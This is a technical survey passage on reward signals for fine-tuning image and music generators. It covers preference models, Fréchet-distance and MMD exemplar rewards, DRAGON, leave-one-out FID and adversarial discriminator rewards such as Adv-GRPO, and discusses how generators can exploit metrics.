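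The group tested this on 631 users of Pick-a-Pic, the collection behind PickScore, by predicting 50 held-out choices per user. Accuracy was about 77%, 5.5 to 7.9 points higher than with shared weights, and it also improved for users with only 11 to 20 training pairs. Some of the apparent noise in pooled votes is therefore predictable from who is voting. The gain may not come entirely from learning users' tastes, since people tend to return to the same kinds of prompt and a model could learn what works for those.

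There is less evidence that the personal scores lead to images people like better. Bai, Hu and colleagues kept the generator fixed and adjusted its starting noise to raise each user's score, which avoids training a separate generator for every user. The resulting images won 63% of comparisons with the ordinary ones, but GPT-5.5 judged them rather than the users, based on a profile it had inferred from each user's past choices.

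*PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does without a score. Its system turns a few images that a person liked or disliked into an embedding and feeds it to the generator along with the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced most of the training data by simulating about 50,000 users, each with a list of some fifty likes and dislikes. Because all of those tastes can be put into words, the simulated data gave the system little chance to learn tastes that can't be. The researchers added choices by real Pick-a-Pic users but removed images that clashed with widely shared preferences, which is an odd step when the aim is to learn individual taste.

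The remaining weakness is the effort of collecting judgements. A team that wants looser drumming has to collect new ones, because none of TuneJury's 17,554 training pairs came from asking someone which clip had the looser drumming. It may not need many, since DRAGON's aesthetic predictor was trained on 1,676 rated clips. Machine labels can also help. CMI-RM averaged 72.2% on Ma, Xia and colleagues' test choices for musicality and instructions when trained on about 6,600 human-labelled examples alone, and 76.1% when also trained on the 110,000 machine-labelled pairs.

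*Seeing Through Preferences* (Bansal, Srivastava and Karande, 2026) expands a set of 7,459 human-labelled pairs by making altered copies of each preferred image that keep its subject but change its appearance or structure. It uses ImageReward and an aesthetic score to select a varied set of copies, and treats every selected copy as worse than the original. This produces many close comparisons without more human labelling, but no person has confirmed that each copy is worse. The choice of alterations also determines what a generator can learn from the comparisons. It can learn that a distorted face is worse than an intact one, but the comparisons add no information about which of two good pictures people would choose.

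## Using a set of examples as the target

A team that wants looser drumming could collect recordings by drummers who play that way, instead of defining looseness or asking listeners to compare clips. It would then embed the recordings with an encoder of its choice and reward the generator for clips with similar embeddings. Bai and colleagues built DRAGON around sets of examples like this.

Someone still has to decide what is good, but they do it by picking examples. The encoder then determines which outputs count as similar to them. If the examples are all fifty-year-old recordings and the encoder detects tape hiss, adding hiss to an output will also raise its reward.

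### The Fréchet distance

A set of embeddings is a cloud of points, and the Fréchet distance compares two clouds by their centres and their spread. Let $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ be the mean and covariance of the reference embeddings, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ those of the generated ones. The covariance matrix records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. The distance is

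$$\text{FD}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\,\Sigma_g\,\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big),$$

where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better, so the reward is the distance with a minus sign. With embeddings from Inception-v3, an older image classifier, the result is FID. The audio version is FAD, whichever encoder supplies the embeddings. (The DRAGON paper misprints the last term, with a plus sign and no factor of two. Under that formula, two identical sets would not be at distance zero.)

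If each embedding is a single number, the formula shrinks to

$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Take a reference with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A batch with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 is slightly off-centre and gets 0.25. A batch with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 is perfectly centred but gets 0.64, because its clips are nearly all alike. A preference model scores one output at a time and can't penalise this.

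The distance depends only on means and covariances, so it misses other differences. Suppose −1 stands for quiet piano and 1 for loud rock, and the reference contains equal amounts of each and nothing in between. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. A bell-shaped batch with the same mean and standard deviation is at distance 0, although most of its clips are moderately loud and neither piano nor rock. The formula also doesn't include the prompt, so the distance might not change if a generator answered every request for piano with rock and vice versa.

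Estimating the distance also takes many samples. An Inception embedding has 2,048 numbers, so its covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate. Researchers normally compute FID from 50,000 images, which is too many to generate for every training update.

### Scoring one clip or a whole batch

DRAGON works with rewards that score a single clip and with rewards that score a whole batch:

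| What the reward compares | Example |
|---|---|
| One clip with nothing else | A score learned from human ratings |
| One clip with its own prompt | CLAP score |
| One clip with the exemplar set | Per-song FAD |
| A batch with the exemplar set | Full-dataset FAD |
| The clips in a batch with each other | Vendi score |

Per-song FAD needs a spread of embeddings from a single clip, so the software cuts the clip into short pieces and computes an embedding for each. It then compares this set with the embeddings of the whole collection. With CLAP, a 32-second clip gives 9 or 25 embeddings of 512 numbers each, depending on how the software cuts it. The generator's own compressor gives 1,836 embeddings of 32 numbers each, which makes the covariance much easier to estimate.

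The Vendi score measures variety without any reference. It scales the embeddings of $n$ clips to length 1, fills an $n\times n$ table with their cosine similarities, divides the table by $n$ and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big),$$

which is roughly the number of completely different clips that would be equally varied. Four clips with nothing in common score 4, four identical clips score 1, and two pairs of identical clips score 2.

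### How DRAGON turns a batch score into training pairs

A batch score doesn't tell the generator which clips to make more often. DRAGON gets that information by rearranging clips between two batches.

Each training step starts with 40 prompts. The current generator makes two clips for each prompt from different random noise, which gives two batches with one clip per prompt. The batch with the higher reward becomes the better set, and the other the worse set. The algorithm then goes through the prompts one at a time, swapping each prompt's two clips between the sets and keeping the swap only if the better set's reward rises. After one pass, the better set scores at least as well as either original batch. This greedy search may miss the best arrangement, but testing every arrangement would mean scoring about a trillion sets.

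For example, suppose there are two prompts, each embedding is a single number, and the reference is the same as before (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The first batch has embeddings of 1 and 1, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0, so its distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The second has 2 and −1, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.5, so its distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and it becomes the better set. Swapping the clips for the first prompt changes the better set to 1 and −1, at distance 0, so the algorithm keeps the swap. Swapping the clips for the second prompt then raises the distance back to 2, so the algorithm undoes that swap. The worse set ends up with 2 and 1, at distance 2.5.

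Both final sets contain a clip with an embedding of 1. In one set, this clip counts as good because it balances a clip at −1, but in the other, it counts as bad. A clip's label depends on the rest of the batch, so the signal is noisier than a separate score for each clip.

The last step trains the generator with a contrastive loss, which moves it towards the better set and away from the worse one. DPO works here because each prompt has one clip in each set. Most of the experiments used KTO, a related loss that takes clips labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs. Like DPO on ACE-Step, KTO compares how well the base model and the current model reconstruct a noised clip. Let $A$ be the base model's squared error minus the current model's. KTO raises $\sigma(\beta(A-\bar A))$ for good clips and $\sigma(-\beta(A-\bar A))$ for bad ones, where $\bar A$ is the batch average of $A$, or zero if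 that average is negative. In the group's comparison, DPO gave slightly better results and more stable training, while KTO improved the model faster.

DRAGON needs no gradient from the reward, and, as with Flow-GRPO, 10 denoising steps instead of 40 were enough for the training samples.

### What DRAGON's experiments found

Bai and colleagues started with a diffusion model that Adobe had trained on 3,600 hours of licensed instrumental music. They fine-tuned it separately on each of 20 rewards and tested each version on 2,185 prompts. On average, a fine-tuned version beat the base model in 81% of comparisons on the reward it was trained on.

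That figure shows that DRAGON can raise many kinds of reward, but not how much the music improved. A small but consistent gain produces a high win rate. In one run, the full-dataset FAD fell by less than 2%, from 0.983 to 0.967, yet the fine-tuned model won 85% of the comparisons. Checking whether a measure outside the reward also improved is more informative.

For this, the group used the aesthetics predictor trained on ratings they had collected. 63 people gave 2,301 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, to 1,676 clips, all but 119 of which came from music generators. The predictor takes CLAP embeddings of the audio without the prompt. On clips left out of training, its scores correlated at 0.58 with the ratings, and the average rank correlation among clips for the same prompt was 0.48. The group also normalised the loudness of all audio so that loudness alone couldn't raise the score.

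CLAP score correlated much more weakly with the same ratings, at 0.19 overall and 0.14 among clips for the same prompt. Training on CLAP score still raised the predicted aesthetics score for 69% of prompts, compared with 85% for training on the aesthetics predictor itself.

The table shows results for some of the exemplar sets. "Adobe" is the pretraining collection, and "Song Describer" is a public collection from which the group used 585 instrumental pieces. The last two columns show the share of prompts on which the fine-tuned model outscored the base model, so 50% means no overall change.

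| Reward | Exemplar set | Encoder | Own reward | Predicted aesthetics | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-song FAD | Adobe audio | Generator's compressor | 94% | 78% | 51% |
| Per-song FAD | Adobe audio | CLAP | 74% | 62% | 52% |
| Per-song FAD | Adobe captions | CLAP | 84% | 78% | 65% |
| Per-song FAD | Song Describer audio | CLAP | 56% | 49% | 46% |
| Per-song FAD | Song Describer captions | CLAP | 70% | 50% | 56% |
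| Full-dataset FAD | Adobe audio | CLAP | 74% | 58% | 46% |
| Full-dataset FAD | Adobe captions | CLAP | 85% | 69% | 60% |
| Full-dataset FAD | Song Describer audio | CLAP | 83% | 48% | 49% |

The first row is the best evidence for the approach. The reward used no ratings, yet it improved predicted aesthetics nearly as often as training on the predictor did. The predictor and the reward use different encoders, so a quirk of CLAP can't explain this gain, though it might explain the gains in the other rows. Listeners also preferred this version to the base model.

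Per-song FAD reduced variety, lowering the Vendi score by 17.7% on average, while full-dataset FAD lowered it by 3.2%. This difference is expected from the formula, because per-song FAD pulls each clip towards the same target separately, even if the clips all end up alike, whereas a batch of similar clips has a poor full-dataset FAD. Using the Vendi score itself as the reward raised it by 41%, but the music sounded worse. Choosing at random between the Vendi and aesthetics rewards at each training step improved both.

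### Choosing the examples

Matching an exemplar set can fail to improve quality when the set doesn't suit the prompts. All the training prompts came from Adobe's collection. When Song Describer was the target, the generator usually moved closer to it, but predicted aesthetics stayed flat or got slightly worse. If the prompts describe one mix of music and the examples contain another, the generator can match the examples only by drifting away from the prompts.

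Bai and colleagues also suspect that Song Describer's smaller size and less consistent quality played a part. But one comparison points to the mismatch between prompts and examples. When they tested the generator on Song Describer prompts, training with Adobe prompts and Adobe examples had brought its output closer to Song Describer, while training with Adobe prompts and Song Describer examples had not. A team should therefore choose examples that its own prompts could plausibly have produced.

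More surprisingly, written descriptions of music worked better than the music itself when CLAP was the encoder. Per-song FAD to captions also correlated better with human ratings. The group suggests this is because CLAP's text encoder had learned from a wider range of material than its audio encoder.

Caption embeddings lie too far from those of any music for a generator to reach them, so captions probably act more as a direction to move in. The FAD between Adobe's captions and Adobe's recordings is nearly 1, compared with about 0.1 between the two collections of recordings. In the per-song run, the average distance to the captions fell only from 1.58 to 1.48.

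Captions don't have to describe real recordings. The group had a language model, Mixtral, write 10,506 descriptions of imaginary music and kept the 870 that together best matched the statistics of Adobe's captions. Per-song FAD to these descriptions improved predicted aesthetics for 66% of prompts. The figure was only 53% when the target was a set of prompts that people had typed into a music generator, perhaps because people describe the music they want less fully than a caption does.

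A set of examples can also pass on qualities that nobody meant to choose. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 to match 60,000 images made by GPT-4o. The model still followed prompts recognisably, but it took on the stylised look of GPT-4o's images. Some teams would welcome that look, but it is a nuisance for a team that only wanted better composition. The same problem would arise with the drumming recordings if they all came from one studio. Varying everything except the drumming would help, but that requires a larger collection and some idea of what else the recordings have in common.

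When DRAGON uses audio examples as the target, training needs only the mean and covariance of their embeddings. A company could supply these to a partner without handing over the recordings.

### From one distance to a reward for each image

DRAGON compares two small batches. Later methods for images estimate the distance from larger samples and find other ways to divide the credit.

*Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a method called subset-replace to SiT, a model that generates images for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The generator makes 5,000 images spread evenly over the categories. The software then replaces 50 of them, chosen at random, with new images from the same categories and computes the FID of the changed set against real photographs. The 50 new images all receive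 the negative of this FID as their reward. Repeating this with other groups of 50 gives a range of rewards, and training favours the groups that scored best. Every 10 updates, the current generator makes a fresh set of 5,000 images.

This gives one reward for every 50 images, which is much more informative than one for 50,000. The reward is still noisy, partly because it also depends on which images the software removed. Swapping 50 images worked better than swapping 100 or 200. The effect of the main set's size was less clear, since 7,500 images did worse than both 5,000 and 10,000.

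After 450 updates, FID had fallen from 8.30 to 5.77. The Fréchet distance computed with DINOv2, an encoder not used in training, also fell, from 230 to 165. Training the same model on ImageReward, a preference model, raised FID to 34.26. The images lost variety, and many developed strange rainbow patterns.

The gap between FIDs of 5.77 and 34.26 exaggerates the advantage, because only one of the two runs used FID as its reward. Li and colleagues also trained the ImageReward version until its reward stopped rising, which makes over-optimisation more likely. The rainbow patterns are still a real failure, and a distance that penalises lack of variety should help prevent them. A further limitation is that training added random noise at every denoising step, and the gain was negligible with the deterministic sampler that people normally use. Li and colleagues then used the reward to choose how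 to average eight saved copies of another generator. This needs no added noise, and it lowered FID from 3.74 to 3.52.

Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis (2026), in *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards*, go further and give every image its own reward. Their leave-one-out FID, or LOO-FID, is

$$r_j=\text{FD}(\text{all images except } j)-\text{FD}(\text{all images}).$$

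The reward is positive if removing image $j$ would increase the distance. The method keeps a running average of the means and variances from earlier batches so that the reward doesn't depend too much on the current batch. It also ignores how the dimensions vary together, which made the calculation about 18 times as fast in one test.

Passaro and colleagues derive the limit of this calculation, in which each image counts for a vanishingly small share of the total. With one-number embeddings, their formula for the reward of an output $x$ becomes

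$$r(x)=-2(\mu_g-\mu_r)\,x-\Big(1-\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_g}\Big)(x-\mu_g)^2 .$$

For the off-centre batch from earlier, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, this gives $r(x)=-x$, so lower values get more reward and the batch moves back towards 0. For the batch with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, it gives $r(x)=4x^2$, so the clips furthest from 0 get the most reward and the batch spreads out. Passaro and colleagues use the base model's outputs as the reference, so the examples limit how far the model drifts instead of giving it a new target.

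Baran and colleagues trained LlamaGen-L, which generates images token by token, with a reward that combined LOO-FID, CLIP and the preference model HPSv2. FID fell from 4.64 to 3.83, whereas it rose to 6.21 with only CLIP and HPSv2. The improvement also depended on a KL penalty and a bonus for varied token choices. With LOO-FID still in the reward, removing the penalty raised FID to 10.14, and removing the bonus instead raised it to 4.96.

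When people compared images generated without classifier-free guidance, they found the fine-tuned model's image more realistic in 318 pairs and the original model's in 149, with 103 ties. With guidance, the counts were 117 and 102, with 41 ties, and that difference could be chance.

Baran and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of continuing ordinary training on the good examples. This gave an FID of 4.54 after 5,000 updates, compared with 3.83 after 600 updates with rewards. Ordinary training can also do harm when there are few examples. In *Calibrating Generative Models to Feature Distributions with MMD Finetuning*, Diamant and Trippe (2026) wanted a molecule generator to match the chemical features of 174 known antibiotics. Training directly on the antibiotics made the generator produce more impossible molecules. Their method, kCGM, matched the features better and produced fewer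 impossible molecules than before.

kCGM replaces the Fréchet distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For a similarity function $k$, generated outputs $y$ and examples $z$, it is

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')].$$

Minimising the MMD makes outputs more similar to the examples and less similar to each other. With a suitable $k$, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it would detect the difference between the piano-and-rock reference and the moderately loud batch. Sample averages estimate it without bias, which is useful for small batches. Diamant and Trippe tested kCGM on molecules, proteins and DNA but not on images or sound, so its usefulness for media is still uncertain.

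### Choosing the encoder

Unlike these methods, which treat the distance as a black box, Yang and colleagues backpropagate through it, which gives a useful way to compare encoders. They keep running averages of the means and covariances over many batches but compute gradients only for the current batch of 1,024 images. Training with the running averages lowered FID from 3.31 to 0.81, whereas estimating the distance from a single batch raised it to 3.84. They mostly trained generators that make an image in one step, so the gradient didn't have to pass through a long sampling chain.

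They fine-tuned the same ImageNet generator with different encoders. To compare distances across encoders, they divided each one by the distance that real photographs from a separate test set get with the same encoder. A ratio of 1 therefore means the generated images score as well as real photographs. The last two columns give the ratio for CLIP, which they did not use in training, and the average ratio over six encoders, including CLIP.

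| Encoder used for the reward | FID | CLIP ratio | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.31 | 23.3 | 13.7 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.1 | 10.8 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.8 | 8.5 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.8 | 5.9 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| Real photographs | 1.68 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Training with DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP made FID worse than the base model's but brought the images much closer to real ones on average. In the sample images, these generators produced better-structured objects than the generator with the lowest FID. Choosing by FID alone would have ruled out three generators whose images looked better. Using three encoders together gave the best average and nearly the lowest FID, so a combination is a sensible default for images.

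Audio preparation can matter nearly as much as the encoder. CLAP accepts 10 seconds of sound, so longer clips must be split into pieces. Bai and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. One normalises the loudness of the whole clip and takes a piece every second. The other normalises each piece separately, takes fewer of them and adds a compressed version of the whole clip. The FAD between the two methods' embeddings of the same recordings was 0.069, not far below the FAD of about 0.1 between two different music collections.

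Only the second method gave a per-song FAD that was useful for ranking clips made for the same prompt. The first method, which is standard for FAD, gave scores whose correlation with human ratings was close to zero. The group used the first method for audio examples and the second for captions, so the captions' advantage in training may come partly from this difference in preparation. A team can check for this with little effort by scoring several clips for each prompt and comparing the ranking with a few human ratings.

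### When the distance improves and the images don't

The table above gives a reason to be wary of relying on a Fréchet distance. Real photographs have an FID of 1.68, and several generators get below 1. By this measure, the generators' images resemble the training photographs more than other real photographs do. But when Yang and colleagues asked people to compare images, even their most successful generator lost to real photographs. People in the same study preferred the fine-tuned generators to their base models, so the training did improve the images, but the distance stopped being a reliable guide before they were as good as photographs.

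In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that FID can improve while images get visibly worse. They froze a generator and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image. The pattern they found covers the images in visible speckle but improves FID from 3.31 to 2.56. They also found this problem, which they call Fréchet hacking, in ordinary training with Inception as the encoder. Between updates 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception distance fell by 29% while the CLIP distance rose by 8.5%.

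DRAGON reports a similar case in music. When the reward was full-dataset FAD to Song Describer's recordings, with CLAP as the encoder, the generator moved closer to those recordings in 83% of 1,000 comparisons. When the distance was measured with the generator's own compressor instead, it moved closer in none.

Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models*, left the generators unchanged and trained only the decoder, the part that turns a finished code into pixels. This lowered the average ratio over six encoders by 34% to 60% across 11 models. A decoder can sharpen textures and remove artefacts but can do little to change what a picture shows or how it is composed, so a large part of the distance seems to reflect fine detail. Fine detail is worth improving, but a team that chose its examples for their composition could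 see the reward rise without the composition getting better.

Keeping some encoders out of the reward makes such failures easier to detect. Fang and colleagues trained with three encoders and tested with three others. The average distance improved, as did the distances for two of the test encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP. But the distance for the third, ConvNeXt, got worse in five of the eight models that generate images token by token, and the average alone would not have shown this.

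Adding the test encoders to the reward would close some gaps, but a generator might then exploit anything that none of them detect. Gao and colleagues argue that any fixed set of encoders has this weakness, so they train an additional encoder during the run to detect remaining differences between real and generated images.

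## Training a reward to tell reference images from generated ones

A discriminator changes during training, unlike a Fréchet distance with fixed encoders. It learns to tell reference images from the generator's current outputs, and its estimate of how much an output looks like a reference image is the reward for that output. If the generator learns a trick that earns a high reward, outputs that use it become negative examples in the next round of discriminator training, which can lower the reward for that trick.

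The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in 2014, in which the generator learns directly from the discriminator's gradient. Most of the methods below use only the discriminator's score, so they work with GRPO and other algorithms that treat the reward as a black box.

### Why the reward has to keep changing

A discriminator $D$ gives each image a score between 0 and 1. Its usual training loss is

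$$-\mathbb{E}_{x_r}[\log D(x_r)]-\mathbb{E}_{x_g}[\log(1-D(x_g))],$$

where $x_r$ is a reference image and $x_g$ a generated one. If references have the distribution $q$ and generated images the distribution $p_\theta$, the loss is lowest when

$$D(x)=\frac{q(x)}{q(x)+p_\theta(x)}.$$

Suppose half the references have soft light and half have hard light, but only 10% of the generator's images have soft light. The ideal discriminator gives soft light a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83, and hard light 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.36. Training the generator on these scores makes soft light more common. If the discriminator stayed fixed, soft light would always score higher, and the generator could end up producing nothing else. If the discriminator is retrained as the generator changes, the scores move closer together as the generator's mix approaches an even split, where both are 0.5.

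A preference model has no such stopping point, because its score for soft light stays the same however common soft light becomes.

### Adv-GRPO

Mao and colleagues applied this idea to text-to-image generators in November 2025, with a method called Adv-GRPO. They had noticed that existing reward models gave low scores to many high-quality images. In Adv-GRPO, the generator maximises the usual GRPO objective, with the reward model's score as the reward, and the reward model minimises the discriminator loss above.

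One version starts with PickScore as the reward model and tracks its average scores for the reference and generated images. PickScore stays unchanged as long as the references score higher. Once the generated images score higher, the researchers treat this as a sign of over-optimisation and retrain the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to separate the two sets. This happens whether the generator is exploiting PickScore or has become better than the references, so the references may limit how far the generator can improve.

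Another version doesn't need a preference model. It uses DINO as a frozen encoder and trains only a small classifier $h$ on top. The classifier scores the embedding of the whole image, $f_{\text{cls}}$, and a random selection $S$ of the patch embeddings $f_j$:

$$R(x)=0.7\,h(f_{\text{cls}})+0.3\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}h(f_j).$$

This classifier has a slightly different loss, $\max(0,1-h)$ for references and $\max(0,1+h)$ for generated images, where $h$ is the classifier's score. A reference that scores 0.4 adds 0.6 to the loss, while one that scores above 1 adds nothing, so training concentrates on images the classifier doesn't yet separate clearly.

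Some rewards are programs, such as text recognition software that checks the lettering in an image. A program can't learn to be a discriminator, so the group adds a similarity term instead:

$$R=\lambda\,R_{\text{program}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{sim}_{\text{CLIP}}(x_g,x_r).$$

The second term is the CLIP similarity between the generated image and a reference, which discourages the generator from degrading the rest of the picture to make text readable. Neither term changes during training, so this version isn't adversarial and lacks the protection that retraining the reward gives.

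The group trained Stable Diffusion 3 with eight reference images per prompt, all made by Qwen-Image. The automatic scores were:

| Reward used in training | Measure | Stable Diffusion 3 | Flow-GRPO | Adv-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | PickScore | 21.70 | 22.82 | 22.78 |
| Text recognition | Text accuracy | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| DINO classifier | PickScore | 21.70 | – | 21.90 |
| DINO classifier | Text accuracy | 0.59 | – | 0.69 |
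| DINO classifier | GenEval | 0.61 | – | 0.69 |

In the first two rows, Adv-GRPO does no better than Flow-GRPO on the measure that both were trained to raise. But people preferred its images in most comparisons, so its advantage is in qualities those measures miss. Adding a KL penalty to Flow-GRPO instead limited its scores to 21.84 and 0.80, and ordinary fine-tuning without a reward gave 21.60 and 0.68.

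The gains in text accuracy and GenEval with the DINO classifier are surprising because the classifier never receives the prompt, so it can't check whether a sign has the right word on it. One likely reason for the gains is that Qwen-Image's pictures have clear lettering and well-formed objects, which help distinguish them from Stable Diffusion 3's.

The method may not need many references. With only 200 reference images, the generated images' DINO similarity to the references was 0.621, the same as with the full set and up from 0.592 before training. However, the reward also used DINO, so this measure could miss other ways in which having fewer references makes the images worse.

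Changing the references changes what the generator learns. With anime or science fiction pictures as references, Stable Diffusion 3 took on those styles while still drawing what the prompts described. The evidence is a set of sample images, with no measurements, but the result is expected because the loss does not separate style from quality. The generator can learn any feature that distinguishes the references from its own images.

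### The case against FID and preference models

In *AdaGen*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared an adversarial reward with the two obvious alternatives. Their generator was a masked model that started with every image token hidden and filled them in over eight steps. They left its weights unchanged and trained a small network to choose its settings at each step, such as the strength of classifier-free guidance. They had made the same comparison in an earlier paper, *AdaNAT* (2024).

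With FID as the reward, training failed completely when settings were chosen separately for each image, ending at an FID of 55.4. The group attributes this to the fact that FID doesn't score images individually. Training succeeded when all images shared the same settings, reaching an FID of 2.56, but many of the images were blurry or distorted.

Fine-tuning with ImageReward, a preference model, made the images look better but gave them similar poses, sizes and orientations. The adversarial reward produced good, varied images, although their FID was worse (2.86 versus 2.56).

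The case for this approach is weaker than it sounds. The claims about quality and variety rest on sample images, without human ratings. The objection that FID can't score single images is also somewhat weaker now that methods such as leave-one-out FID give each image its own reward. And a network that controls only 32 settings per image has fewer ways to exploit a reward than a generator whose weights can all change.

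In the same study, Ni and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator after training and used it to pick the best of several images. With three extra attempts per image, along with a related method for choosing between partial images, FID fell from 2.28 to 1.81. With six extra attempts, it rose to 1.90. The increase is small, but it fits the soft-light example, in which relying too heavily on a fixed discriminator overshoots the target.

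### Photographs instead of preference labels

References can also be real photographs. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference data has a basic flaw, because most of it compares generated images with one another. If both images have defects, the label shows which is less bad but not what a good image looks like. A reward model trained on such labels can have the same limits.

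Their alternative starts with 25,096 professional photographs from HPDv3, the collection behind HPSv3. They keep the more colourful ones and use an old inpainting model to repaint the most eye-catching region of each. The result is usually worse than the original, so the two images form a pair that nobody has to label. They discard pairs whose PickScores differ little, then keep the 512 whose photographs score highest. The whole process takes about 52 hours on one consumer graphics card.

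Training has two stages. The first contrasts photographs with the generator's current outputs, as a discriminator would, but without a separate network. As in DRAGON's loss, let $A$ be the base model's squared error on a noised image minus the current model's. The loss is

$$\max\big(-0.001,\ A_{\text{generated}}-A_{\text{photo}}\big),$$

which trains the generator until its improvement on photographs exceeds its improvement on its own outputs by at least 0.001. The second stage is ordinary DPO, with each photograph preferred to its repainted copy.

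Chen and colleagues compared the result with DPO on 851,000 human-labelled pairs. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the scores were:

| Measure | Base model | DPO on human labels | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.70 | 22.80 |
| ImageReward | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.30 | 3.47 | 3.46 |
| HPSv3 | 10.03 | 10.79 | 12.77 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.26 |
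| LAION aesthetic predictor | 5.44 | 5.44 | 5.55 |

Matching or beating DPO with so little data is impressive, but some of these gains were to be expected. HPSv3 was trained on the same collection of photographs as examples of high quality, so it should give higher scores to a generator trained to resemble them. PickScore helped to choose the pairs, but that can't explain all of the gain in PickScore. In tests on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, training without any filtering still raised it from 20.65 to 20.88, compared with 21.04 for the full method.

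The generator seems to learn different things from the two stages. On the older model, the first stage alone produced most of the gain in HPSv3, while the second alone produced most of the gain in DeQA.

Photographs may also help with images in other styles. In a test with 18 people, most preferred the new model to the base model for 11 of 15 anime prompts and 11 of 15 concept art prompts. Most preferred it to the DPO model for 9 of the anime prompts and 10 of the concept art prompts. Fifteen prompts per style are too few to be conclusive, particularly for the comparison with DPO.

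One of the group's experiments weakens the argument for using real images. When they replaced the photographs with popular AI-generated images from Civitai, a sharing site, the older model scored higher on all six measures. Its HPSv3 score was 8.67, compared with 7.33 for photographs, and its DeQA score was 4.01, compared with 3.96. The scoring models were trained partly on generated images and may favour them. Even so, how well people select the references seems to matter more than whether they are photographs.

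### Learning the wrong difference

Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's images passed on their stylised look. Adv-GRPO carries the same risk because the DINO classifier gives higher scores to images that look more like Qwen-Image's output. Photographs don't have this problem, but they reflect the tastes of the people who took and selected them.

A discriminator can also rely on differences nobody cares about. If every reference was once a compressed JPEG file and no generated image was, the discriminator may tell them apart by faint traces of compression. Using the same image size, file format and processing for both sets removes the most obvious clues.

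Matched pairs are a stronger safeguard. Each of Chen and colleagues' repainted photographs has the same subject, background and layout as the original, which removes most irrelevant differences. A music team that wanted looser drumming could pair recordings of loose drummers with copies in which software has moved every hit exactly onto the beat. A discriminator trained on these pairs couldn't tell the originals from the copies by the sound of the room or the drum kit, although it might still use editing artefacts.

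### Adversarial training for music and audio

There seems to be no published equivalent of Adv-GRPO for recorded music or other audio. The closest work on music uses chord symbols instead of sound. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. When the reward measured mainly how well the chords fit the melody, the model repeated a few safe chords, and one musician complained of hearing "the same two chords".

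The group added a discriminator that takes only the chords as input and learns to tell generated chords from those in real songs. It gives repetitive chords a low score, and the reward for fit still penalizes varied chords that ignore the melody. In simulations, this restored variety without making the harmony worse. Variety fell again when they removed only the discriminator, which is good evidence that it was responsible. Both versions had a KL penalty, which wasn't enough on its own to prevent the repetition.

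For recorded sound, *Stable Audio 3* (2026) trains a generator against a discriminator that compares real and generated clips with the same prompt. It uses the discriminator's gradient directly as part of the loss, as a GAN does, which is practical because the generator learns to make a clip in one step. An additional loss trains the discriminator to account for the prompt's meaning, which Adv-GRPO's DINO classifier can't do. This shows that adversarial training is workable for audio, but not how well a discriminator would work as a reward for GRPO or DiffusionNFT.

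### Training two models at once

The generator and the discriminator have to learn at compatible speeds. If the discriminator gets far ahead, it gives every generated output nearly the same low score, and the generator learns little. If it falls far behind, the generator can exploit it like any fixed reward. The reward also changes as the discriminator trains, so a rising average reward doesn't necessarily mean the outputs are improving.

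Update schedules differ widely between teams. Mao and colleagues update the DINO classifier ten times for each generator update. Wu, Brade and colleagues began with one discriminator update for every five generator updates. After that, they updated the discriminator only when its recent average reward, $-\log(1-D)$, exceeded 1. For a single output, that corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.63, which means the discriminator was mistaking generated outputs for reference ones fairly often. The schedules may differ because of how much each discriminator has to learn, since Mao and colleagues train a small classifier on a frozen encoder and Wu, Brade and colleagues train an entire network. A new project will probably have to find its own schedule.

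Mao and colleagues also report that generated images scored higher than the references throughout training. An ideal discriminator would never give generated images the higher average, so this suggests that their reward model lagged behind the generator. Retraining the reward model may have reduced over-optimisation, but it didn't raise the references' scores above those of the generated images.

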